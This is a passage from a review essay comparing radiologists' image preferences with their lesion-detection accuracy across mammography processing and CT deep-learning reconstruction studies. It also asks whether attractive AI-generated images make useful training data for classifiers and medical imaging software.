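Other researchers did find an effect on accuracy. Zanca, Van Ongeval and colleagues (2008), in *Performance evaluation of image processing algorithms in digital mammography*, started with 200 normal mammograms and added simulated clusters of microcalcifications to half of them. They processed every image with five commercial products, and five observers searched for the clusters. The JAFROC figure of merit, which gives credit only for marks in the right place, differed significantly between products:

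| Product | Figure of merit |
|---|---|
| Siemens OpView2 | 0.758 |
| IMS Raffaello Mammo 1.2 | 0.747 |
| Agfa Musica1 | 0.736 |
| Sectra Sigmoid | 0.706 |
| Siemens OpView1 | 0.703 |

The best and worst products were two versions from the same company, which had also made the scanner. They differed by 0.055, about the size of difference that Cole and colleagues' study could easily have missed. Zanca and colleagues had the advantage of using the same observers for all five products and knowing where every cluster was. They warn against treating the result as an overall ranking, since it covers only one kind of lesion.

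The effect of image processing depended on the kind of lesion. In 2014 Lucy Warren and colleagues tested three settings of the processing software from Hologic, another scanner manufacturer, with seven experienced readers. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the figure of merit for calcification clusters was 0.65 with the standard setting, which enhances the image most. It was significantly lower with a low-contrast setting (0.63) and a setting that imitates film (0.61). For other cancers, such as masses, the setting made no significant difference. *Effect of image processing version on detection of non-calcification cancers* (Warren, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) had already reported the same result for 80 such cancers, but apparently used many of the same images, so the two findings are probably not independent.

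Pisano and colleagues had warned that choosing digital images because they resembled film might limit the new technology's accuracy. Warren's result supports this warning, at least for calcifications. Calcifications are tiny, so software that strengthens fine detail probably helps more with them than with masses.

### Processing that changed suspicion

Processing can also change how worried readers are without changing how well they tell cancer from healthy tissue. In *Increase in perceived case suspiciousness due to local contrast optimisation* (2011), Visser, Veldkamp and colleagues showed six Dutch screening radiologists 263 cases, 43 of them with cancer. Each radiologist read every case twice, at least a month apart, once with GE's standard processing and once with an added step called Premium View. This step separates coarse structures from fine ones, adjusts each and adds them back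 together, so that small structures stand out more.

The average AUC did not differ significantly between standard processing (0.909) and Premium View (0.917). But all six radiologists tended to give higher suspicion scores with Premium View, four of them significantly so. On average, they rated the Premium View version as more suspicious in 47.5% of cases and the standard version in 32.1%. The imbalance was greatest for women whom the screening programme had originally passed as normal. Premium View got the higher score about twice as often as standard processing for these women, compared with 1.4 times as often for women with cancer.

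If radiologists kept the same threshold for recalling a woman, they would therefore send more healthy women for further tests when using the new processing. Visser and colleagues cite a clinic whose recall rate rose after it switched to Premium View. Part of the reason may be that radiologists compare each mammogram with the woman's previous one. The earlier images in this study were scans of film, and the Premium View images looked less like them.

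Cole and colleagues' results may show the same effect. CLAHE had the lowest specificity on all three scanners, and on the GE scanner, where the AUCs were nearly equal, it also had the highest sensitivity. A lower threshold would produce this pattern. However, the same six people read all the CLAHE images, so they may have been more cautious than the other readers.

Visser and colleagues warn that preference studies can mislead if investigators show radiologists only malignant lesions. The radiologists may well prefer the high-contrast version because the lesions are easier to see, but the investigators would never learn that healthy tissue also looks more suspicious. Developers who collect preferences for a generative model can make the same mistake if all their test prompts call for the quality they are trying to increase.

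### The missing comparison

None of these detection studies reports preference ratings for the images it tested, so it is unclear whether Zanca's observers preferred the best-performing product. Boita and colleagues later collected both measures and found that the two broadly agreed, but they compared levels of image quality, not rival processing methods.

*How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation* reports a related experiment. Fifteen breast screening radiologists, who knew where the lesions were, viewed increasingly degraded versions of 45 mammograms and chose the worst version they would still accept, on a scale from 1 (the original) to 7. They typically stopped at level 2 for contrast, whether it was increased or reduced, and at level 3 for correlated (blotchy) noise. They accepted less blur for calcifications than for soft tissue, which makes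 sense for such small objects. The experiment measured the radiologists' confidence in their own ability, but did not test how many lesions they would have found at each level.

*Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) reports that some suppliers still adjust mammogram processing to suit local radiologists' preferences.

### Iterative reconstruction after 2009

Something similar happened in CT when iterative reconstruction reached hospitals in 2009. *Protocol Optimization Considerations for Implementing Deep Learning CT Reconstruction* (Szczykutowicz, 2021) reports that early tests on water phantoms showed noise reductions of about 75%. Achieving the same reduction with filtered back projection (FBP) would take 16 times the dose. Many hospitals tried instead to keep noise at the same level and cut the dose.

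Szczykutowicz reports that early studies of blood vessels in patients were promising, but that radiologists got worse at detecting lesions in routine abdominal scans. Contrast is one likely reason, because some iterative methods smoothed faint differences more than strong ones and so kept bone sharper than soft tissue. A vessel full of contrast agent is bright and has a clear edge, whereas a liver metastasis may differ only slightly from the tissue around it.

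Radiologists also complained that the images looked plastic, waxy or blotchy. Physicists can measure this with the noise power spectrum, which shows how much of the noise is fine grain and how much is broader patches. Szczykutowicz and colleagues, four of whom worked for GE, scanned a water phantom and confirmed that GE's iterative method at full strength shifted the noise towards broader patches.

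To see why that can hide a lesion, suppose a full-dose FBP scan has noise of 10 HU in each pixel, independent of its neighbours. Averaged over a lesion of 26 pixels, the noise is 10/√26, or about 2 HU. Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles both figures, to 20 HU and 4 HU. Software then removes fine grain until the noise per pixel is back to 10 HU, but leaves the broader patches of noise. The measured noise now matches the full-dose scan, but the noise averaged over the lesion is still 4 HU, so the lesion is only half as distinct. The remaining noise is also blotchier, because the fine grain has gone.

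In this example the blotches and the hidden lesion have the same cause, so a radiologist who disliked the texture would have been right to be wary. At Szczykutowicz's hospital, radiologists disliked the texture at high strengths, so the hospital never used more than 50% in patients. It preferred 20%, although GE recommended 50%. A lower setting limits the smoothing, but it can't recover information lost by cutting the dose.

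The evidence linking radiologists' dislike of the images to poorer detection is indirect. The complaints were about texture, but the abdominal study compared reduced-dose scans with standard ones, so some of the drop in detection may have come from the lower dose alone. Szczykutowicz cites no study that tested whether the radiologists who disliked the images most missed more lesions, or whether more lesions were missed on the most disliked images.

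The complaints influenced what manufacturers built next. In the same phantom tests, GE's deep-learning method reduced noise while keeping a grain like FBP's, even at its highest strength.

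## Does deep-learning reconstruction help radiologists find lesions?

Major scanner manufacturers now offer deep-learning reconstruction (DLR). *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors* credits it with better images, more accurate diagnosis and lower doses of radiation. Plenty of evidence shows that radiologists prefer DLR images, but studies of how much disease they find have given mixed results. Most of these studies concern the liver.

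### Better ratings, more missed lesions

Jensen and colleagues studied 51 people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Each person had a standard-dose and a reduced-dose scan in the same breath hold, so the lesions were the same and the contrast agent had little time to move. They reconstructed the standard-dose scans with filtered back projection (FBP) and the reduced-dose scans with GE's DLR. Three radiologists then looked for lesions, judged whether each was benign or malignant, stated their confidence, and scored image quality.

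| | Standard dose, FBP | Reduced dose, DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Average dose index (milligrays, mGy) | 34.9 | 12.2 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio of metastases | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Lesions of 5 mm or less detected | 63 of 65 (96.9%) | 47 of 65 (72.3%) |
| All lesions correctly characterised | 129 of 161 (80.1%) | 108 of 161 (67.1%) |

The radiologists rated the deep-learning reconstruction (DLR) images significantly better than the standard scans, and the contrast-to-noise ratio was also higher. But they missed 18 of the smallest lesions on the DLR images, compared with 2 on the standard scans. The 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates (60% to 83% with DLR and 89% to 100% with standard scans) do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Detection did not differ for lesions larger than 5 mm.

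The radiologists were also less confident about the lesions on the reduced-dose scans, even though they thought the images were better. Their lower confidence in individual findings hinted at a problem that was not apparent from their overall scores.

Radiology Business' *Deep learning decreases CT radiation dose by 65%* presented the study as a success for DLR. That is reasonable if a doctor only needs to find lesions larger than 5 mm, but not if smaller ones would change treatment.

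The study can't show whether DLR caused the extra misses, because the dose and the algorithm changed together. The lower dose might have hidden the 18 lesions with either algorithm. DLR might have erased some that FBP would have shown at the same dose. Or radiologists might have missed even more at that dose with FBP. To find out, investigators would also need readings of the low-dose scans with FBP and of the standard-dose scans with DLR.

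The dose is a likely cause. In an earlier study led by Corey Jensen, iterative reconstruction (IR) was not enough to maintain radiologists' performance at a reduced dose in similar patients, according to Radiology Business.

### Separating the dose from the algorithm

In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Kristin Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases three times after a single injection of contrast agent, at average doses of 14.2, 7.8 and 5.1 mGy. They reconstructed every scan with both GE's hybrid IR at a 50% setting and GE's DLR at its strongest setting.

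Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, searched all six sets of images in random order without knowing the dose or algorithm. A third established the reference standard from the standard-dose scans and all of the patient's earlier and later imaging. The patients had 348 lesions of 20 mm or less, of which 233 were 10 mm or less. For those 233, the results were:

| Dose | Noise, IR | Noise, DLR | Detected, IR | Detected, DLR |
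|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 mGy | 11.2 HU | 7.0 HU | 185 (79.4%) | 184 (79.0%) |
| 7.8 mGy | 13.5 HU | 8.1 HU | 130 (55.8%) | 128 (54.9%) |
| 5.1 mGy | 15.4 HU | 8.8 HU | 102 (43.8%) | 105 (45.1%) |

On average, deep-learning reconstruction cut the noise by 40% and raised the contrast-to-noise ratio between liver and muscle by 67%. But the radiologists found almost the same number of lesions with both algorithms, and far fewer with either when the dose was lower.

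Noise and CNR would have been misleading guides for choosing the dose. The lowest-dose DLR images had less noise than the standard-dose IR images (8.8 against 11.2 HU) and a higher CNR (6.3 against 5.6), but radiologists found only 105 small lesions on them, against 185 on the standard-dose images. By the square-root rule, cutting the dose from 14.2 to 5.1 mGy should raise noise by about two-thirds. Noise rose by only 38% with IR and 26% with DLR, so processing hid much of the data loss.

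The effect of DLR may depend on lesion size. Of the 64 lesions of 5 mm or less, the radiologists found slightly fewer with DLR at all three doses (42 against 43, 29 against 32, and 16 against 21). Of the 169 lesions between 5 and 10 mm, they found the same number at the standard dose and slightly more with DLR at the two lower doses, with the largest gap at the lowest dose (89 against 81). These differences could easily be chance, but denoising that blurs the smallest details would produce the same pattern. For lesions larger than 10 mm, detection was only slightly lower with lowest-dose DLR (87%) than with standard-dose IR (90%).

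Njølstad and colleagues counted a lesion as detected if either radiologist marked it with at least intermediate confidence. This makes the detection rates higher than one radiologist would achieve. On standard-dose IR images, for example, the two radiologists found 252 and 247 of the 348 lesions separately and 289 between them. The rule could also hide an effect of DLR on individual radiologists, but their separate results show only a small one. Each radiologist found more lesions with DLR at every dose, but never more than eight extra, and false alarms were about equally common with both algorithms.

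The result leaves open whether one algorithm is better than the other. In a statistical model that allowed for patients having several lesions, DLR multiplied the odds of detection by 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.49). If readers had a 55% chance of finding a lesion with IR, their chance with DLR could be anywhere from 50% to 65%.

The lower-dose scans also came slightly later, when the liver was about 6 HU less bright, and this may have made lesions harder to see. It can't have affected the comparison between algorithms, because they used the same scans. It also doesn't explain the drop between the two lower doses, because Njølstad and colleagues varied the order of those scans and the liver's brightness differed by only 0.7 HU between them.

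Nobody rated the images in this study, so it does not directly test whether preference is misleading. But it suggests that the lower dose, more than the software, caused the misses in Corey Jensen's study. The reduced dose in Jensen's study (12.2 mGy) was close to the standard dose in Oslo (14.2 mGy), and the detection rates for the smallest lesions with DLR were also fairly close, at 72% and 66%. The comparison is rough because the patients, readers and DLR strength differed.

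### A larger benefit in phantoms

The Oslo group had earlier found a clear benefit from DLR using a phantom, a model of the upper abdomen with faint lesions 4 to 8 mm wide in its liver (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2022, *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*). Ten radiologists, eight medical physicists and two radiographers took a forced-choice test, each judging 600 pairs of small images covering five doses and five reconstructions.

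Detection improved with the strength of DLR. At 10 mGy, readers picked the correct image 12.3 percentage points more often with high-strength DLR than with FBP, and 9.8 points more often than with 50% IR. The gains were smaller at higher doses, where readers were already finding most lesions. At 20 and 25 mGy, the advantage over IR was no longer significant. Low-strength DLR was no better than IR at any dose.

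Njølstad and colleagues fitted curves to these results to estimate how far the dose could fall without affecting detection. They estimated that the dose with high-strength DLR could be 55% lower than with FBP and 42% lower than with IR.

Their later study of patients came close to testing this estimate, using the same DLR strength and IR setting. When the dose fell by 46%, detection of small lesions fell from 79% to 55%. The extra four percentage points of dose reduction beyond the estimate can hardly explain such a large loss.

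The forced-choice test was probably too easy in ways that favoured DLR. Readers knew that one of the two images contained lesions, and they did not have to search a whole liver. The background was uniform, so the lesions were hidden mainly by noise, which DLR is good at removing. In the patient study, readers also mistook blood vessels, bile ducts and patches of fat for lesions, and denoising does not remove these.

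Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, used phantoms with realistic anatomy. They started with a CT image of a young woman's neck, added a 1 cm lesion in one of eight places beside the throat, and printed each version in a material that absorbs X-rays. A ninth phantom had no lesion. Thirteen radiologists examined 936 images each, at six doses from 0.5 to 5.2 mGy. They rated their confidence that a lesion was present and outlined any they saw. The table gives the areas under the ordinary ROC curve and the localisation (LROC) curve, which counts a lesion only if the reader's outline matched it closely enough:

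| Reconstruction | ROC area | LROC area |
|---|---|---|
| DLR | 0.724 | 0.407 |
| IR | 0.696 | 0.338 |
| FBP | 0.671 | 0.313 |

DLR was significantly better than IR and FBP on both measures. The improvement was larger on the measure that took lesion location into account, so DLR helped readers locate lesions as well as identify the images that contained them.

Raising the dose tenfold improved detection surprisingly little. The LROC area rose from 0.387 to 0.399 with DLR and from 0.242 to 0.339 with FBP. Bellmann and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier phantom studies to the realistic background. If the surrounding anatomy hides a lesion, a higher dose does not help much. Lesion size may also matter, since lesions larger than 1 cm in the Oslo patients were fairly easy to find at low doses too. All the neck phantoms had the same anatomy, so the result may not hold for other necks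 and is even less certain to hold for livers.

### The same scan, reconstructed in different ways

Investigators can compare algorithms in patients without extra radiation by reconstructing one scan several times. Caruso, De Santis and colleagues (2023), in *Low-dose liver CT*, did this with scans of 50 cancer patients with 130 liver lesions. Of the 33 lesions 5 mm or smaller, two radiologists found 32 with medium-strength DLR and 26 with 50% IR. They detected larger lesions about equally well with both. They correctly characterised 122 of the 130 lesions with DLR and 114 with IR.

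In this study, radiologists' image-quality ratings were consistent with their detection results. Medium-strength DLR received a median score of 5 out of 5, compared with 4 for IR. High-strength DLR had the least noise (10.6 HU, against 15.0 HU at medium strength) but also scored only 4. Caruso and colleagues did not test detection at high strength, so it is unclear whether the radiologists' preferred medium setting is also better for finding lesions. Only 25 of the lesions were metastases, so the study provides limited evidence about finding cancer.

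Kanan, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, studied 121 patients with liver metastases. Two readers counted the metastases on four reconstructions of each scan, with a month between sessions, and stopped counting at ten per patient. The totals were:

| Reader | IR | DLR, low | DLR, medium | DLR, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 673 | 679 | 680 | 686 |
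| Senior radiologist | 686 | 674 | 674 | 733 |

The senior radiologist counted significantly more lesions with high-strength deep-learning reconstruction (DLR) than with any other version, while the trainee's totals did not differ significantly between versions. Both readers thought high-strength DLR had the best image quality and showed metastases most clearly.

A higher count is not necessarily more accurate, and Kanan and colleagues did not check every mark against a reference standard. Every patient had metastases, so the study could not measure false alarms in healthy livers. The limit of ten may also have hidden differences in the patients with the most disease.

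The follow-up of disagreements is better evidence. In 12 patients, both readers counted more metastases with high-strength DLR than with IR. A third radiologist, who did not know which version was which, confirmed the difference in ten of them. Other scans showed that the IR readings had missed 14 real metastases, with a median size of 7 mm. Both readers counted more with IR in only two patients, and further checks confirmed the difference in one of them, who had an 11 mm metastasis that both readers had missed with DLR. A ten-to-one split is unlikely to be due to chance, so DLR probably did help, though in only about 8% of patients.

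Other same-dose studies have had mixed results. Okimoto, Yasaka and colleagues (2023), in *Improving detection performance of hepatocellular carcinoma and interobserver agreement*, compared DLR with hybrid IR in 49 patients, 26 of whom had primary liver cancer, and reported better detection with DLR. But Njølstad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which no strength of DLR changed detection of 25 small liver lesions at the standard dose.

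A study of blood clots in the leg veins shows how much ratings and accuracy can differ even at the same dose. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography*, had three readers look for clots in 51 patients, 20 of whom had them. The same readers rated the images at least two weeks after the detection test. All three gave DLR significantly higher scores for overall quality than IR or FBP. The most experienced reader rated 36 of the 51 DLR scans as either better than standard or excellent, but none of the FBP scans.

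That reader's AUC was 0.798 with DLR and 0.802 with FBP. Averaged over the three readers, it was 0.745 with DLR, 0.752 with IR and 0.742 with FBP. With only 20 diseased patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Asari and colleagues suggest that the clots may already have been too visible to leave much room for improvement. Readers nearly always found clots longer than 5 cm, so this may be true of those, but they missed many shorter clots with every reconstruction.

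Ratings and detection agreed in a study of brain metastases by the same Tokyo group. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, compared ordinary DLR with a version that also produces a sharper image with smaller pixels. Three readers examined MRI scans of 47 patients with 117 metastases in total. All three rated the sharper version significantly higher for overall quality. They also detected metastases more accurately with it, and their average JAFROC figure of merit rose from 0.797 to 0.842 (p = 0.042).

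Most of this gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. Together, the three readers found 280 of a possible 351 metastases with the sharper images and 273 with the ordinary ones, though one reader found slightly fewer with the sharper images. All three raised fewer false alarms with the sharper images, roughly a quarter fewer in total, but the drop was significant for only one reader. Sharper images may have made small vessels easier to recognise.

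The confidence interval for the improvement (0.002 to 0.088) only just excludes zero, and the readings of each patient could be as little as a week apart, less than the four weeks the FDA recommends. Because both versions used deep learning, the study also doesn't show how DLR compares with older methods.

### How far can the dose fall?

Hospitals often want DLR so that they can lower the radiation dose rather than improve scans at the current dose. A trial in Zhengzhou, China, enrolled 154 patients with 305 liver lesions. Each patient had a full-dose scan (13.6 mGy on average) and a second scan at 70%, 50% or 30% of that dose. Three radiologists rated the images and then looked for metastases.

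At 70% and 50% of the dose, detection with DLR was non-inferior to detection with full-dose FBP and IR. At 30%, it was worse for lesions smaller than 1 cm, with a figure of merit 0.112 lower than with full-dose FBP. The radiologists nevertheless rated the overall quality of the 30% DLR images about the same as that of full-dose FBP images, though they rated full-dose IR higher than either. Comparing quality ratings only with FBP would therefore have made the lowest dose look acceptable. At each dose, they rated DLR above FBP and IR at the same dose, but detection did not differ significantly between the three.

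The trial is more encouraging than the Oslo study, in which readers missed many more small lesions at about half the dose. This may be partly because the lesions in Zhengzhou were larger, averaging about 15 mm compared with 9 mm in Oslo. The trial also used a non-inferiority margin of 0.10, so a fairly large loss could have passed. Its analysis gave each patient with metastases the same total weight, whereas the Oslo detection rates gave more weight to patients with many lesions. These differences do not fully explain why small lesions passed the test at half dose in one study and not in the other.

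Two other studies support using lower doses with DLR. According to Kanan and colleagues, a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues found that DLR at a third of the dose performed comparably to standard-dose IR in detecting malignant liver tumours. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing* describes a study that combined DLR with dual-energy CT and cut the dose by 45%. Readers detected 97.1% of lesions on standard scans and either 97.8% or 95.9% on the lower-dose scans, depending on how the images were computed.

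Dual-energy CT measures absorption at two X-ray energies, and these measurements can be used to calculate images in which the contrast agent appears brighter. This increases the difference in brightness between a metastasis and the surrounding liver, which denoising cannot do. DLR may therefore explain only part of the second result.

### Replacing the readers with an index

Reader studies are too slow for a hospital to repeat whenever it changes a setting. Researchers at Duke University and elsewhere therefore tried to predict radiologists' performance from the patients' scans alone. To do this, Zarei and colleagues calculated a detectability index, d′, for the patients in Corey Jensen's study. A program measured sharpness at the edge of the skin and noise in a uniform part of the body. It combined these with the size and contrast of a typical lesion, a model of the eye's sensitivity, and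 "internal noise" to represent a human observer's inconsistency.

They compared the index with the radiologists' accuracy in judging whether lesions were malignant:

| Lesion size | Accuracy, FBP → DLR | Conventional d′, FBP → DLR | Revised d′, FBP → DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm or less | 47.7% → 35.4% | 1.07 → 1.43 | 0.11 → 0.10 |
| 6 to 10 mm | 91.7% → 77.8% | 2.96 → 3.81 | 0.30 → 0.26 |
| More than 10 mm | 95.8% → 95.8% | 6.08 → 7.98 | 0.61 → 0.54 |

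Within each set of images, both the conventional index and accuracy rose with lesion size. But when the hospital switched to reduced-dose DLR, the index rose by about 30% in every size group, while accuracy fell or stayed the same. A hospital using the index to judge whether the switch helped radiologists find lesions would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Part of the cause may be how the index measures sharpness. The boundary between skin and air has very high contrast, and a neural network can keep it sharp while blurring a faint metastasis. Zarei and colleagues instead suspect that the index handles the observer's internal noise badly when DLR changes the image's texture. In their revised index, internal noise varies with the fineness of the detail.

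The revised index moved in the same direction as radiologists' accuracy for small and medium lesions, but this was not an independent test. A computer search chose the index's settings using the same radiologists' results, and rejected any that made the index and accuracy move in opposite directions. No single set of values worked for both kinds of image, so Zarei and colleagues gave DLR its own value for one setting. Even then, the index fell by 11% for the largest lesions, where accuracy had not changed. They conclude that the new index can "robustly reflect" clinical performance, but they would need to show that it works on new patients without refitting.

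### Why the results conflict

Six of the patient studies collected both ratings and detection results. Listing them by what changed between the images makes the findings look less contradictory:

| Study | Comparison | Ratings with the newer method | Detection with the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruso and colleagues | Same scan | Higher | Better for lesions of 5 mm or less |
| Kanan and colleagues | Same scan | Higher | More metastases for one of two readers |
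| Asari and colleagues, leg veins | Same scan | Higher | No clear difference |
| Asari and colleagues, brain | Same scan | Higher | Better |
| Jensen and colleagues | 35% of the dose | Higher | Worse for lesions of 5 mm or less |
| Zhengzhou trial | 30% of the dose, against FBP | About the same | Worse for lesions under 1 cm |

When readers compared versions of the same scan, they appeared to detect lesions at least as well on the version they preferred, though these studies were fairly small. When the dose was also reduced, they rated the images the same or higher but missed more small lesions. On this evidence, preference is a reasonable guide to choosing an algorithm for a given scan, though it can exaggerate the benefit, but a poor guide to setting the radiation dose. Denoising can hide the noise caused by a lower dose without restoring the lost information.

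The starting level of noise may explain some of the disagreement between the same-scan studies. Caruso's and Kanan's groups used 1.25 mm slices, and muscle noise with IR averaged 21 and 16 HU. The Oslo group used 2.5 mm slices, and the corresponding noise at standard dose was 11 HU. Thicker slices average out more noise, which leaves less for DLR to improve. This can't be the whole explanation, because DLR did not clearly help at the lowest dose in Oslo either, where muscle noise was 15 HU.

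In both phantom studies, DLR had a larger advantage over FBP than over IR, which already removes some noise. A hospital that already uses IR should therefore expect less benefit from DLR than the comparisons with FBP suggest. Differences in results between organs could also partly reflect differences between products, because nearly all the liver studies tested GE's software, while the neck, leg-vein and brain studies tested Canon's.

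Some studies often cited in favour of DLR did not measure detection. Kanan and colleagues mention one by Nakamura and colleagues in which readers rated liver metastases as more conspicuous with DLR. Readers have to know where a lesion is to rate it, so the ratings do not show whether they would have found it unprompted. In the leg-vein study, one reader rated the clots as significantly clearer with DLR than with IR but had a slightly lower AUC with DLR (0.724 against 0.772, a difference that could be due to chance).

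Scores for individual lesions can reveal problems that an overall score hides. Kanan and colleagues cite a study by Kaga and colleagues in which liver lesions, especially small ones, were less conspicuous with strong deep-learning reconstruction than with iterative reconstruction.

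## Do more attractive generated images make better data?

An image generator's pictures usually show nothing that exists, so there is no hidden lesion to find in them and no biopsy to check. But people also use generated images to train other AI systems, and investigators can measure how well the images work for this. They generate, say, 500 pictures each of goldfish, golden retrievers and rocking chairs, and train a classifier (a network that identifies what a picture shows) on those pictures alone. Then they test the classifier on real photographs. In medical imaging terms, the classifier is the observer and the labels on the real photographs are the reference standard. Suman Ravuri and Oriol Vinyals introduced this test in 2019 and called the result the classification accuracy score.

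In a reader study, the observer examines the images under evaluation, whereas here the observer is a classifier that learns from them and is then tested on real ones. A low score can mean that individual pictures are wrong, or that the collection leaves out much of what real photographs contain. For example, a thousand flawless portraits of golden retrievers facing the camera would teach a classifier little about a wet one seen from behind, but nobody could spot that gap by looking at one picture at a time.

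### Newer generators, worse training data

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, applied the test to thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They chose 200 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each model generated 500 images per category, or 100,000 in all, with only the category's name as the prompt. The team trained a ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on each set and tested it on 10,000 real photographs. The table shows eight of the thirteen models:

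| Source of training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
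| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. Training data from the oldest model worked best and data from the newest worked worst, though the decline between them was not steady.

Over the same years, the models got better at following prompts, which Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured with GenEval and CLIPScore. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions, and CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its text overall. Models that scored higher on either measure tended to produce worse training data. The team also describes the newer images as better looking, but nobody rated their appearance, so the study does not directly compare attractiveness with usefulness.

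The trend was the same for two other tasks. At locating objects, networks trained on real photographs had an average precision of 20.2, compared with 11.9 for those trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 3.1 for those trained on Qwen-Image images. At outlining objects, their average overlap with the reference outlines was 75.2%, 49.3% and 12.6% respectively. Both tests reused the images from the classification experiment, so they don't show whether the trend would hold for a new set of images.

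The last column of the table shows that training did not simply fail. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures correctly classified 97.9% of new pictures from the same model. Networks trained on real photographs also recognised generated images fairly well, so most pictures showed what the prompt asked for.

The sets lacked variety. To measure this, the team used a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together, and marked out a neighbourhood around each real photograph. Coverage is the share of real photographs with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. Density measures how heavily generated images are concentrated in those neighbourhoods. If every generated retriever is a studio portrait, the few real studio portraits will have many generated neighbours and the real photographs of retrievers in lakes will have none,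 so density is high and coverage is low. Many of the poorest training sets had this pattern. Sets from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and Sana, another 2024 model, scored low on both measures, which suggests that their images were more generally unlike real photographs. The sample pictures are consistent with these scores. Newer models often place the object in the centre of the frame against a plain or blurred background, and Stable Diffusion XL tends to produce images that look like artwork.

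Individual images also had faults, mostly in fine detail. Adamkiewicz and colleagues converted the images to depth maps, which keep shapes but discard colour and texture. The disadvantage of generated images shrank when classifiers were trained on these maps, and grew when the classifier was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which contain texture but no overall shape. When the images were filtered, the gap was also larger for fine detail than for broad changes in brightness.

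Some of the detail is lost in compression, because these generators work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. The team passed real photographs through the compression step of three generators and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy with fine detail alone fell from 51.6% to between 37% and 38%, but accuracy with the full images fell only from 73.0% to about 70%. The compression step in Stable Diffusion 1.5 did about as much damage as the one in Flux, so compression can't explain why newer models did worse.

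Longer prompts recovered part of the loss. A language model described each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators used those descriptions as prompts. Coverage and accuracy rose, and Qwen-Image, which had done worst with bare category names, was among the models that did well. Newer models can evidently produce varied images but don't by default, which may suit a person who types "golden retriever" and wants one good picture. Texture hardly improved, however. The method also has limited practical value, because anyone with 100,000 real photographs to describe could train on them instead.

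The study doesn't show that preference training caused the decline, because the models also differ in size, design and training data, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not compare versions with and without preference training. Training on people's choices could plausibly narrow a model's output towards polished, centred pictures, but other changes can also lower accuracy. One is distillation, which trains a model to finish an image in about four steps instead of 50. Accuracy was 30.5% with Stable Diffusion XL and 10.3% with its distilled "turbo" version. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it was 28.2% with the original and 15.0% with the distilled version.

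### Realism and usefulness in synthetic medical images

Privacy rules make patients' scans hard to share, and rare diseases supply few of them, so researchers generate synthetic scans for training diagnostic software. A common way to evaluate these is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images as groups. A network first reduces each image to a set of features. For a single feature, the distance is

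(μ_real − μ_generated)² + (σ_real − σ_generated)²

where μ is the average of that feature over the group and σ is its standard deviation. The full version does the same for thousands of features at once and also takes account of how they vary together. Lower is better.

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) compared such distances with clinicians' opinions. They trained 16 generators on chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and heart MRI. For each generator, five specialists looked at ten real and ten generated images, said which were real, and rated the realism of each from 1 to 3.

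Distances based on networks trained on everyday photographs ranked the generators roughly as the specialists did. Distances based on networks trained on medical scans were less reliable, and on liver CT they ranked the specialists' favourite generator among the worst. The best distance correlated only 0.475 with the specialists' realism ratings. Woodland and colleagues call this correlation significant, but its p-value was 0.064, above their stated threshold of 0.05.

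The realism test also missed some serious faults. Specialists judged 48% of the images from one chest X-ray generator to be real, the same share as for the generator that radiologists ranked best. But a thoracic radiologist who reviewed a larger sample of 35 images from the first generator found obviously distorted anatomy in several. Woodland and colleagues did not test whether any of the images were useful for a clinical task.

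Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, came closer to doing so. They altered real brain MRI scans in known ways, then compared how far the usual metrics changed with how well existing software could outline tumours or blood vessels. The standard score for an outline is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (area of overlap) / (area of one outline + area of the other)

The Dice score equals 1 when the software's outline matches the true one exactly. Generated scans have no true outline, so the team trained another network to predict the score from the scan and the software's outline.

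Blurring the edges of tumours lowered the predicted Dice score from 0.948 to 0.845, while FID and nearly all other metrics barely changed. Their insensitivity to blurred edges is a serious flaw because surgeons and radiotherapists need to know where a tumour ends. The evidence would be stronger if Deo and colleagues had reported actual Dice scores for this experiment, which they could have calculated because the real scans came with true tumour outlines.

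The metrics also ranked the generators differently from the software. For scans of blood vessels, several distances were better for a generative adversarial network than for a variational autoencoder (two older types of generator). But the predicted Dice score was lower for the adversarial network, at 0.67, than for the autoencoder, at 0.86.

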